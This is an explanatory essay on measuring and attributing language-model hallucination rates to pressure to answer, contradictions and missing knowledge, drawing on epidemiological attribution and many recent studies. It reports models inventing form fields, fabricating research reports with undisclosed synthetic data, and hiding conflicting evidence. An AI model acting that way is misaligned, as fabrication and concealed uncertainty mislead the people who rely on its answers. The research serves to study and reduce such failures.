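# Separating the causes of language model hallucination and measuring how much each contributes

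## What a hallucination rate is and what it means to attribute it to a cause

A language model is a program that continues text, and when asked a question it sometimes produces an answer that is fluent, specific and false. Researchers call such answers hallucinations and have published hallucination rates for many models. They have done much less work to measure how much of a rate would disappear if nothing pushed the model towards a complete answer, how much comes from conflicting information, and how much comes from facts the model never learned. Splitting a rate this way requires defining both the rate and what it means to attribute part of it to a cause.

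### Why one prompt gives many answers

A model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Suppose that after "She was born in" a model gives 60% to "1912", 30% to "1921" and the rest to other years. Over a hundred new conversations, about sixty answers will be 1912 and about thirty will be 1921. Each answer is a single random draw, so you can infer little about the other ninety-nine from any one of them.

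A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the software picks a token. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so in theory the answer should repeat exactly, but it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that sending one open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The texts differed because the server handles requests in batches, and the batch size varies with other people's traffic. Batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and rounding makes the sum depend on that order. Rewriting the routines so that batch size no longer affected the result made all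 1,000 texts identical.

Most experimenters use a commercial service and cannot change its code, and some cannot even set the temperature. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, a request to Claude Opus 5 with a non-default temperature returns an error. DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts the setting but ignores it. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a field experiment with a graduate economics exam, confirmed this by sending one prompt twice at temperature zero. The final answers matched, but the derivations differed token by token. The sensible course is therefore to accept the randomness and repeat the question.

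A trial is one fresh run of one prompt, together with a grade. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three trials it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. They also asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered "2" or "3", though the correct number is one. In both cases the answers varied between trials, but all of them were graded wrong.

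### Grading a trial

Each trial is graded as correct, hallucinated (a false answer with no expression of uncertainty), or abstained (the model declines to answer or replies that it does not know). The hallucination rate is the share of trials graded hallucinated, for one question or averaged over a set of questions.

Researchers are far from agreeing on what counts as a hallucination. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue for defining it as confident incorrectness, and they group answers like "I am not sure but maybe ..." with plain abstentions. They audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined the word as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and 4 said they had done so.

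Graders must also decide how to count other borderline answers. "Sometime in spring" is a wrong answer to the birthday question, but the grading instructions in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) exclude answers that are wrong but vague. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has a fourth grade, partially correct, for near misses such as "25" when the reference answer is 24.8. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compares answers with the model's training text, not with the world. By that standard, a model whose training text ends in September 2023 is out of date, but not hallucinating, if it names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics. The same answer is a hallucination under the true-or-false standard.

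The grader is usually another language model, which also makes mistakes. When Bang and colleagues checked theirs, it was right about whether a model had abstained 96.67% of the time and about whether an answer was correct 95.56% of the time.

The hallucination rate also depends on the denominator. Bang and colleagues divide wrong answers by attempted answers, while Jackson and colleagues divide them by all answers that are not correct, including abstentions. The table applies each rule to two models' results on the short factual questions in *HalluLens*. The shares of all trials and of trials not correct are calculated from the published figures.

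| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 83% | 4% |
| Correct | 9% | 53% |
| Hallucinated, as a share of all trials | 8% | 43% |
| Hallucinated, as a share of attempted answers | 48% | 45% |
| Hallucinated, as a share of trials not correct | 9% | 91% |

The two models look nearly alike, fivefold different or tenfold different on the same answers, depending on how the rate is calculated. This choice also matters for attribution. Suppose a new instruction makes a model abstain more often, withholding the same proportion of its right and wrong answers. The share of all trials that end in a hallucination falls, but the share among attempted answers stays the same. An experimenter who tracked only attempted answers would therefore conclude that the instruction had no effect. The share of all trials is the safer quantity to divide among causes.

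### What an average conceals

Suppose an experimenter runs ten trials on each of three questions.

| Question | Correct | Hallucinated | Abstained | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 0 | 100% |
| B | 6 | 3 | 1 | 30% |
| C | 3 | 2 | 5 | 20% |
| All three | 9 | 15 | 6 | 50% |

The average hallucination rate is 50%, but none of the three questions has that rate. The model gets question A wrong every time, which accounts for two thirds of the hallucinations. If it got each of the three questions wrong five times in ten, the average would still be 50%, but one would probably look for a different explanation. A model that always gets A wrong may lack the fact or may have learned a falsehood, whereas on B it can produce the right answer and sometimes doesn't.

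Real question sets contain questions like A. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), several people separately ran the model GPT-4.1 on GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. The model was confidently wrong in everyone's runs on 28% of the questions, and in at least one person's runs on 50%. These errors depend partly on how the question is laid out. When the experimenters shuffled the answer options on 48 questions, the content of GPT-4.1's majority answer stayed the same on only 56% of them, so saying that the model always fails a question means only that it always fails with that particular prompt.

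Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, found that average accuracy also hid changes in individual answers when they varied the form of the prompt. On the medical benchmark Med-HALT, average accuracy moved by about half a percentage point between forms, yet typical models changed their answer on more than half of the questions. Accuracy was broadly similar on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, but the errors there mostly persisted across forms, so similar scores can reflect different kinds of failure.

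Repeating a question helps measure how often a model gets it wrong only if the experimenter includes the repeated answers in the measurement. *Place Matters*, a 2025 comparison of answers to legal queries, sampled every query ten times because identical queries gave varying responses at temperature 0, but graded only the most frequent response. That is a reasonable way to pick one answer, but it discards the error rate for each question. A question the model gets wrong four times in ten can be recorded as a success.

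### Three candidate mechanisms

A process in the model or its situation is a mechanism if changing it, while holding everything else fixed, changes the hallucination rate. Three candidates recur in the literature.

Pressure to answer is anything in training, scoring or the prompt that makes a complete answer more likely than an abstention. Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students who guess on an exam because a blank answer earns no points. For example, a prompt might ask the model to fill in a form that includes a person's date of birth and allows no empty fields. The model fills in a date, whether or not anything in its training supports it.

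A contradiction exists when the prompt, the training data, or the two together contain incompatible answers to the same question. For example, two web pages in a prompt might give different founding years for a company, and the model might copy the wrong one. Bang and colleagues give an example of conflict between the prompt and the training data, in which a document places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars but the training data place them in Paris. One can express the degree of conflict in bits.

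A model is missing knowledge of a fact if no way of asking, without added information, gets it to answer correctly. The standard example is an obscure person's birthday, which can't be inferred from other people's birthdays. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on hallucination for such facts. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model that has only been pretrained should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. A wrong answer doesn't prove that knowledge is missing, because the model may answer correctly when the question is reworded. Kim and colleagues therefore classify errors by asking again.

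These three causes may not cover every hallucination, so a split among them needs to leave room for a remainder. For example, Kalai and colleagues attribute the miscounted Ds to a poor model of the task, which does not clearly fit under pressure, conflict or an absent fact.

Surveys give longer lists of causes. Kalai and colleagues repeat nine factors from an earlier survey, including overconfidence, randomness in decoding and the snowballing of early mistakes. Bang and colleagues name three sources, which are limited knowledge, contradictory or noisy data, and modelling error. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) lists ten causes, of which three arise in the data, three in training and four when the model answers. None of these lists includes a measured share for any cause. Lamba and colleagues add that hallucinations rarely arise from a single mechanism. If that is right,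 researchers would have to decide how to count an error that two causes produced together before they could measure each cause's share.

### What "due to" can mean

Epidemiologists have argued for decades about what it means to attribute part of a disease rate to a cause, and the same question arises for hallucination rates. Someone who asks how much of a hallucination rate is due to a cause X may want any of three quantities.

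One is the effect of removal: how far would the rate fall if X were gone? Write $R$ for the observed rate and $R_{-X}$ for the rate without X. The share is then

$$\frac{R - R_{-X}}{R}.$$

This has the form of the attributable fraction. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* (Levine, 2006) defines that fraction as the difference between the average risk in a population and the risk among unexposed people, divided by the average risk.

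Another meaning is production, the share of individual errors in which X played a part. Epidemiologists distinguish production from removal with two terms from Greenland and Robins, which *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* explains. An etiologic case is a patient whose disease the exposure helped to cause. An excess case is a patient who would not have fallen ill during the study period without the exposure. Every excess case is etiologic, but an etiologic case is not an excess case if a second cause would have brought on the disease in that period anyway. Removal counts only excess cases, and Levine notes that the attributable fraction will usually greatly underestimate the share of disease in which the exposure had a causal role.

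The remaining quantity is explained variation, the share of the spread in hallucination rates across questions that is associated with differences in X.

These can differ widely when an error needs two causes at once. Such errors are the norm in epidemiology's sufficient-component-cause model, in which, as *Sufficient component cause simulations* summarizes it, no cause produces the outcome alone. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions and lacks the answer to 40 of them. It answers correctly when it has the answer. When it doesn't, it guesses wrongly if the prompt demands an answer and abstains otherwise. The prompt demands an answer every time, so the hallucination rate is 40%.

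| Quantity | Pressure to answer | Missing knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the rate after removal | 100% | 100% |
| Errors in which it played a part | 100% | 100% |
| Variation between questions that it explains | 0% | 100% |

Suppose a model must answer every question on a test but lacks 40 of the facts it needs. Removing the demand to answer would turn every hallucination into an abstention, while supplying the 40 facts would turn every hallucination into a correct answer. By this measure, each cause is responsible for the whole hallucination rate, and the two shares add up to 200%. The demand to answer explains none of the variation between questions, because it is the same for all of them.

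If instead only half of the questions carry the demand, spread evenly over those the model can and cannot answer, the rate drops to 20%. Removing either cause would still eliminate all the hallucinations. But pressure now explains 25% of the variation, missing knowledge explains 37.5%, and the combination of the two explains the remaining 37.5%. The model has not changed, but these shares have, because explained variation always depends partly on the mix of prompts.

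The effect of removing a cause, in percentage points, also depends on the mix of questions. The demand adds 40 points on these 100 questions, but would add 5 on a set of the same size where the model lacked only 5 answers. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) makes the general point that a cause's strength depends on how common its partner causes are.

When causes duplicate each other, the effect of removing one can differ from its role in producing the error. Suppose a prompt contains two documents with the same wrong year, and the model copies it. If either document is deleted, the model copies the year from the other one. Measured by removal, each document's share of the error is zero, although between them they produced it. Counting outcomes over repeated trials will not show which document the model drew on.

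Shares that add up to more than 100% therefore don't indicate an arithmetic mistake. The method in *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* does give weights that sum to exactly 100%, by assigning cases to classes of jointly sufficient causes instead of to single exposures. In the example above, it would put all 40 errors in a class labelled "pressure and missing knowledge together", which is accurate but doesn't divide the errors between the two causes. Levine agrees with the statistician Oscar Kempthorne that partitions of causality are meaningless when several factors determine an outcome together. That seems too strong when an experimenter can switch the factors on and off, as is often possible with a prompt, but it is a fair warning about any single percentage reported without the rule used to calculate it.

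Two more of Levine's warnings apply to hallucination. First, a broad enough definition makes any cause look important. If being older than 15 counts as a risk factor for breast cancer, the attributable fraction can reach 100%. "Pressure to answer" could be defined just as broadly, since one could say that merely asking a question exerts pressure. Second, a removal share means little unless the intervention is specified. Reducing obesity through diet, gene therapy or liposuction would have different effects on mortality, so "the deaths due to obesity" has no single value. Similarly, removing the pressure to answer could mean adding one sentence that permits "I don't know" or retraining the model under different scoring, and the two might not lower the hallucination rate by the same amount.

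## Changing the pressure to answer

In the example of the 40 missing facts, the pressure to answer was a demand in the prompt, which an experimenter could delete. Training also creates pressure to answer, and deleting the demand won't remove that.

### Why guessing pays

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. Kalai and colleagues argue that tuning models to do well on such benchmarks teaches them to guess. Even a guess at someone's birthday, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point rubric, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a passable answer that contains hallucinations.

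Deducting points for errors changes the calculation. Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-L$, and the model has a probability $p$ of being right. If it answers, its expected score is

$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)(-L) = p - (1-p)L.$$

This beats the zero for abstaining exactly when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

With $L = 0$ the threshold is zero, so guessing always pays. With $L = 1$ the model should answer only if it is more likely right than wrong, and with $L = 3$ only if its chance is above 75%. (Kalai and colleagues pair the 75% threshold with a penalty of 2 in their preprint, but their own formula gives 3.)

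On OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues compare two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, abstained on 1% of questions and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% and got 22% right and 26% wrong. The table shows what each model would score per 100 questions, alongside the expected score for a single answer with a 60% chance of being right.

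| Penalty $L$ | Answering pays above | One answer at 60% | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 24 | 22 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | −51 | −4 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | −201 | −56 |

Under ordinary scoring, o4-mini scores two points higher than the other model. A penalty of about 0.04 puts the other model ahead, and at $L = 1$ both would score higher by abstaining on every question. The models differ in more than their readiness to guess, so the 49-point gap in errors does not measure the effect of pressure. Measuring that effect requires testing the same model under two levels of pressure.

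### Changing the scoring in training

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, came close to this by putting the penalty into training. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's attempts and adjusts the model to score higher. A right answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0 and a wrong answer scored $-L$. They trained several copies of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, each with a different $L$, on logic puzzles. The copy with $L = 0$ almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With $L$ at 1, 2 or 5, errors fell below 2%, and the copies abstained on most of the hard puzzles but few of the easy ones. The copy with $L = 20$ abstained on everything.

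The loss of right answers is easier to see on the mathematics problems given to a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B. Going from $L = 0$ to $L = 10$ cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% and raised abstentions from almost none to 34.4%. Right answers must therefore have fallen from about 89% to about 63%, a loss of roughly three right answers for every error avoided.

Even here, the copies differed slightly in ways other than $L$. On the puzzles, the penalty for a badly formatted reply was half of $L$, so raising the penalty for errors also raised the penalty for bad formatting. The run with $L = 0$ used slightly different training settings. Training can also make a model abstain too often. In *Abstain-R1* (2026), a model that received no penalty for needless abstention became better at declining unanswerable questions, but its accuracy on answerable ones dropped sharply.

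### Offering or forbidding "I don't know"

Most experimenters can't retrain a model, so they change the prompt. Ideally, the change affects whether the model gives its best guess at each question, but not the guess itself. Experimenters can test this by requiring an answer after every abstention. If the model's guesses are about as accurate under both prompts, the change probably affected mainly how often the model answers.

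*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) included a forced second guess in its experiment. It asked three models questions from PopQA, a benchmark with many obscure facts, with and without an instruction to reply "I don't know" when uncertain. The hallucination rates below are the published share of questions answered multiplied by the published share of those answers that were wrong.

| | GPT-5 mini | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | Llama-3-8B |
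|---|---|---|---|
| Answered, plain prompt | 97% | 99.9% | 96% |
| Answered, with the instruction | 29% | 70% | 0.2% |
| Hallucination rate, plain prompt | 52% | 44% | 66% |
| Hallucination rate, with the instruction | 6% | 23% | under 0.1% |
| Right answers kept, with the instruction | 47% | 84% | 0.6% |

Measured by removal, the instruction accounts for 88% of GPT-5 mini's hallucinations and practically all of Llama's. Llama's share is that high because it stopped answering, so the figure fits the definition but is nearly useless. An order to stay silent would produce the same result. Zong and colleagues therefore take the share of would-be errors that the model withheld and subtract the share of would-be correct answers that it withheld. A model that withholds every error and no correct answers scores 1, and one that abstains without regard to correctness scores 0. GPT-5 mini scored 0.35,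 Gemini 0.31 and Llama 0.006.

The exact wording of a prompt can greatly change how often a model abstains. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four small open models with a prompt that told them to abstain below a 75% chance of being right. They abstained on 20% of questions. Adding one line, which limited the reply to an answer or the words "I abstain", raised this to 91%. That line both names abstention and restricts the reply's format, so Moon tried other lines that did only one of these. A request for brevity lowered abstention to 9%, while permission to abstain, with no threshold or format limit, produced 55%. Naming abstention therefore seems to account for most of the increase. Two paraphrases of the original rule gave 35% and 10%, which is a good reason to test several wordings before attributing a change in abstention to pressure.

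Forbidding abstention is the opposite extreme, and it shows how many correct answers were lost under the milder prompt. With the extra line and a 50% threshold, the final version of OLMo 3, one of the four models, declined 483 of 500 questions. When told never to abstain, it answered 32% of those 483 correctly, so the line had suppressed about 155 correct answers. Because an abstention doesn't show whether the model had the answer, the instruction can also change which errors look like missing knowledge.

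The choice of grader can also create an apparent effect. Without the extra line, many of the models' abstentions came after the first sentence of the reply. A program that searched only the first sentence for an abstention phrase found almost none in three of the four model families. Moon's main grader, a language model, did find them, and it agreed with human-checked labels on 97% of a random sample. If the simpler program were used, an instruction that only made abstentions easier to spot would appear to reduce the pressure to answer.

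### Stating a penalty for errors

A more precise method, suggested by the scoring argument, is to tell the model the penalty for a wrong answer and then raise it. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, with penalties of up to 100 points. At 100 points, answering improves the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 99%. The models hardly changed how often they abstained. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, GPT-5-mini reported an average confidence of 67% at penalties of 10 or more, where the threshold for answering is at least 91%. Only 26% of its decisions to answer or abstain were consistent with its stated confidence. Mohamadi and colleagues had a similar result with 11 leading models of 2025, which typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of answers wrong.

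In other experiments, models changed their behavior somewhat when the scoring changed. Moon summarizes a case study from a later version of Kalai and colleagues' argument, published in *Nature* in 2026. Four leading models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% they still scored worse than a model that always abstained. Zong and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini responded far more to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for errors. Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 left the share of its answers that were wrong at about 42%. Raising the reward from 0.4 to 40 lowered that share to about 29%, though with a wide margin of error.

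A prompt that states a penalty usually also tells the model that it may abstain, so comparing it with a plain prompt mixes the effects of the two changes. Moon separated them by running each threshold with and without the "I abstain" line. With the line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, abstention fell by 5.5 points, though a higher threshold should raise it. Abstention with the line was already at 93%, so it had little room to rise, but that can't explain the fall without the line.

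*Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) also varied the size of the penalty and the wording of the abstention instruction separately. It removed the correct option from multiple-choice questions, so every choice was an error and abstaining never gave up a correct answer. The prompt still offered four points for a correct answer, because removing the offer would have revealed that no option was correct. This design makes errors easy to count, but it can't show how many correct answers an abstention instruction would suppress.

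Moon used two further checks that other experimenters could reuse. The first relies on the fact that a model following a threshold should never decline a question at a low threshold and then answer it at a higher one. On average, the models were inconsistent in this kind of way on 13.5% of questions, and one was on 40%. In the second check, Moon told the models the probability that a candidate answer was correct, so they no longer needed to estimate it. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, they averaged 0.037. Some models partly trusted their own judgement over the stated probability, which makes this result harder to interpret, but uncertainty about their own knowledge is unlikely to fully explain their failure to follow the threshold.

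If a stated penalty leaves the hallucination rate unchanged, the experimenter learns that the sentence did not reduce the pressure to answer, but not how much that pressure contributes. One workaround is to apply the threshold outside the model, by discarding answers whose reported confidence falls below it. When Wang and colleagues did this, GPT-5-mini's average score on the hard questions, rescaled for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. The higher score estimates how the model would do if it acted on its stated confidence, and its usefulness depends on how accurate that confidence is.

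### Demanding every field

Forms put pressure on models to answer even when they don't mention scores. Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, showed 13 models social media posts with the number of likes and replies but not the replies' text, and asked how people were reacting. The models answered in prose, in a form that accepted "insufficient evidence", or in a form that required a value in every field. Since the models couldn't see the replies, any specific account of the reaction was invented. The table gives the share of trials with an invented account for six of the models.

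| | Prose | Form with a way out | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

Usman concludes that the form itself causes hallucination. That fits the GPT-5.5 results very well but the Llama results poorly, because Llama invented reactions in 95% of trials before it was given a form. Haiku's result was zero because it refused to fill in the required form in all 40 trials and explained why in prose. Discarding replies that a program couldn't parse would have removed all of those abstentions from the data.

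Switching from prose to a form changes the grader as well as the pressure to answer, since Usman graded the prose with a language model and the forms with a program. A form also leaves less room to hedge. When GPT-5.5 filled in forms about customer calls that nobody had transcribed, it invented a mood from a fixed list of options in all 20 trials. It never invented a customer quotation, because it could write in that field that no quotation was available. Comparing the two forms isolates the pressure better, because the format and the grader stay the same. When Usman supplied the missing transcripts, all four commercial models filled in every field correctly, so the required form did not harm their answers when the information was there.

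A form can also require a minimum number of entries. In *Padding to k*, Barali and Paudel (2026) asked eight open models to list items, such as the requests in an email, from 558 real documents. When a document contained fewer items than the form's stated minimum, 55.4% of the lists were too long, compared with 34.5% when the form gave no number. Only the difference, about 21 points, is due to the minimum. Two controls support this reading. A stated maximum barely changed the share of overlong lists, and a minimum did not increase it when the document already contained enough items. Most of the padding was real text from the document, such as an email's sign-off, and about half of the padding would pass a check that each entry occurs in the source.

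Telling the models that fewer items were fine removed the effect on average, but they then missed more of the true items. The grader has to count omissions separately from hallucinations to detect both changes. *ExtractBench* (2026) has a suitable rule. It counts a value as omitted if the document contains it but the model leaves it out, and as hallucinated if the model supplies it where the correct entry is empty.

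Telling a model to finish a task no matter what pressures it to answer, much as a form that allows no empty fields does. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) tested seven models on writing research reports when the data were missing. One prompt forbade them to stop, ask for clarification or report failure. Removing those orders reduced undisclosed fabrication from 13 of 63 runs to 2. Yet in the round for which both figures are available, the models completed 12 of 21 reports with synthetic data under each prompt, so the orders mostly affected whether the models disclosed the synthetic data. Pressure had a large effect on hallucination here because disclosed synthetic data do not count as hallucination, but a grader who counted every made-up number would have found almost no effect.

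### Fixing the length of the answer

A model asked for a longer answer has to make more claims. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had GPT-4o write biographies of 183 people, changing only the requested length. They split each biography into single claims and used a language model to check them against Wikipedia and then, if necessary, Google results. This procedure agreed with human judges on 89% of claims. The share of claims with support fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at around 500. For descriptions of 140 things other than people, the share fell less, from 98.1% to 96.9%.

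Three explanations seemed plausible, and Zhao and colleagues tested each on the biographies.

If early errors cause later ones, false claims should cluster. They clustered only slightly. The correlation between one claim being false and the next being false was about 0.1, and it was near zero for claims further apart. The experimenters also planted an error in the first sentence, for instance by changing a birth date, and let the model continue. Support for the first sentence fell from 97.1% to 83.0%, but support for everything after it rose from 90.8% to 91.2%. A wrong birth date is a mild test, since little else in a biography depends on it.

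To test whether longer text is harder for a model to continue accurately, the researchers asked for a section on the person's early life, of varying length, followed by a 200-word section on the person's career, and graded only the career section. As the early-life section grew from 100 to about 400 words, support for the career section fell only from 92.5% to 92.3%. When the first section covered personal life instead, support rose slightly.

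The remaining explanation was that the model uses up the facts it knows well and then turns to facts it knows less well. To test this, the researchers compared 400 words on one topic with 400 words divided between two, and combined the answers so that both conditions covered the same topics at the same total length. Dividing the words raised support from 86.0% to 88.3% for early life and career, and from 82.5% to 85.4% for early life and personal life. Across all topic pairs, the gains ranged from 2.25 to 2.86 percentage points.

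Zhao and colleagues conclude that the main cause is the model running out of facts it knows. The evidence favours this explanation over the other two, but it is indirect, because they never measured what GPT-4o knew about each person. They also tested only that model. If they are right, length is a form of pressure that pushes the model towards facts it doesn't know or is unsure of. Asking for less or supplying more facts could then reduce the same errors.

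Longer answers also have more chances to include a false claim. If 5% of claims are false and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false claim is 40% in an answer with 10 claims and 92% in an answer with 50. Grading whole answers would therefore show the hallucination rate rising steeply with length even if the model were equally accurate on each claim. Experimenters should grade each claim separately, and can also compare accuracy on the points that both the short and long answers cover. If asking for length only made the model add weaker claims, accuracy on those shared points should be the same in both.

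## Changing and measuring contradiction

Language models process a lot of contradictory text. *Conflict Blindness* (Kurfalı, 2026) cites an estimate that about 3.3% of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict something else in it. *Benchmarking LLM’s Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References* collected web passages on 1,814 real questions and found explicit contradictions for 57.2% of the questions. To measure how many hallucinations such contradictions cause, an experimenter has to add a contradiction and change nothing else. This is harder than deleting a demand from a prompt, because adding a contradictory document also lengthens the prompt and gives the model a new answer to copy.

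### Three kinds of contradiction

Contradictions can occur within the prompt, within the training data, or between the two. Each kind needs its own control, a version of the experiment that uses text of the same length and topic but without the contradiction.

| Where the contradiction lies | How to create it | Matched control |
|---|---|---|
| Within the prompt | Insert two documents that give different answers | The same documents, both giving one answer |
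| Between prompt and learned knowledge | Find out what the model believes, then supply a passage that denies it | A passage of the same length and topic that leaves the question open |
| Within the training data | Train a copy of the model on documents that give different answers | Train another copy on the same documents, all giving one answer |

Length matters because long prompts cause errors by themselves. Kurfalı cites experiments in which accuracy fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, even when the models could retrieve all the relevant evidence. Accuracy still fell when blank space replaced the irrelevant text. Unrelated text can also mislead models. *Stochastic Chameleons* examines errors in which models include cues from irrelevant context in their answers. If an experimenter compared a prompt containing two conflicting documents with the bare question, the difference would include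 both effects.

Even with a matched control, introducing a contradiction changes two things. Suppose two documents both give a company's true founding year, and the experimenter changes the year in the second. The prompt now has one more false statement and one fewer true one. A third version, in which the second document doesn't mention the year, separates the two effects. If the model errs in 5% of trials with two true statements, 8% with one true statement and 30% with one true and one false, then the false statement accounts for 22 of the 25 additional percentage points, and the loss of a true statement accounts for the other 3.

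The same problem arises in training. A hundred documents split evenly between two answers contain only fifty statements of the true one, so the controls should include a copy of the model trained on fifty true statements and fifty documents that leave the answer out. Users of a commercial model can't run this experiment, but they can put contradictions into prompts, using invented facts that the model has learned nothing about.

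### Conflicting documents in one prompt

Kurfalı and Östling (2025), in *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, made up a country called Xaltruvia. They inserted three incompatible statements, or "needles", into about 5,000 words of Wikipedia text. The needles gave the country's capital as Dralveth, Fyrundell and Zequarith. Other versions used the same names for a treaty or a biological genus. They varied how often each name appeared (one, two or five times), the order of the names, their place in the document and whether the surrounding text was on a related topic, which gave 1,764 arrangements. They then asked ten models the matching question and recorded whether the reply gave one name, offered several or declined to choose.

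On average, 82.6% of replies gave a single name, 14.2% offered more than one, and 3.1% declined or expressed uncertainty. These figures come mostly from small models. In a pretest with 50 documents, the larger GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 consistently detected the conflict and typically refused to give a single answer, so Kurfalı and Östling left them out of the full experiment.

Repetition strongly influenced which name a model picked. Kurfalı and Östling report this effect as an odds ratio, where the odds of a name are the chance that the model picks it divided by the chance that it doesn't. In the baseline arrangement, stating a name five times instead of once multiplied its odds by 63 for Llama-3.1-8B, but only by 2.3 for Llama-3.3-70B. Some models favored later statements and others earlier ones. Models also favored some invented names over others. In the question about the capital, Zequarith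 had about a twelfth of Dralveth's odds with Llama-3.1-8B, but 1.7 times Dralveth's odds with Qwen2.5-3B.

The hallucination rate that a contradiction produces therefore depends on which side is true. A model that follows repetition will look accurate if the true name appears five times and the false one once, but inaccurate if the experimenter reverses the counts. Experimenters can correct for this by running every conflict several times, with the true answer taking each position, name and number of repetitions in turn.

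Xaltruvia has no true capital, so this experiment can't produce a hallucination rate. The model gives an answer that part of the prompt supports and doesn't mention the part that contradicts it, which Kurfalı calls "conflict blindness." Kurfalı reserves "hallucination" for answers that nothing in the prompt supports. To measure hallucination with this design, an experimenter would have to make one of the inserted statements true.

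A follow-up, *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (Östling and Kurfalı, 2026), came closer to a controlled comparison. Östling and Kurfalı inserted two sentences into each collection of up to 34 news articles, and each sentence named, for example, the original singer of an invented band. The surnames differed in two thirds of the collections and matched in the rest, which served as controls with the same length and topic. They used the single-language controls to check that their 12 models could find a name at all.

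They also wrote the two sentences in different languages and then swapped the languages, keeping the names where they were. If the model chooses the name in the English sentence both times, it must be choosing by language and not by surname. Given 25,000 words of news, GPT-5-mini chose the name in the English sentence both times in 93 of 120 comparisons between English and Russian, and the name in the Russian sentence both times in 4. Östling and Kurfalı conclude that language decides at most about a tenth of cases, but they divide the count for one pair of languages by the total for all ten pairs. The models had no comparable trouble finding names in documents written entirely in Russian.

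The models almost never mentioned the conflict. In collections of about 1,000 words, GPT-5.2 gave both names in only 2 of 3,000 trials. But the prompt ended with an instruction to answer with only the full name, which is a form of pressure to answer. When the experimenters removed it, GPT-5.2 gave both names in 1,113 of 3,000 trials, or 37%, and GPT-5-nano went from 1 trial to 367. Most replies still concealed the conflict, but the instruction caused much of GPT-5.2's apparent failure to notice it. Whether a contradiction can produce hallucinations without any pressure to answer is a separate question. The models also ran at their lowest reasoning effort. Östling and Kurfalı cite other work in which top models, told to look for contradictions, found about 60% of the planted ones.

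Their results also show why conflicting and consistent documents should be the same length. Yi-1.5-9B gave neither name in about 1% of the two-language trials at 1,000 words and in 55% at 25,000 words, although the conflict was the same at both lengths. An experimenter who compared long conflicting documents with short consistent ones would wrongly blame the contradiction for the model's failure to find either sentence.

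### A passage that contradicts what the model has learned

To contradict a model's knowledge, an experimenter must first establish which answers the model accepts as correct. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2026) took questions with more than one acceptable answer from earlier collections, including WikiContradict, a 2024 benchmark of real contradictions in Wikipedia. It asked each model in several wordings whether each answer was correct, and kept a question only if the model consistently accepted one answer and rejected the other. This filter reduces, but does not eliminate, the problem that models tend to agree with whatever the user proposes in a yes-or-no question.

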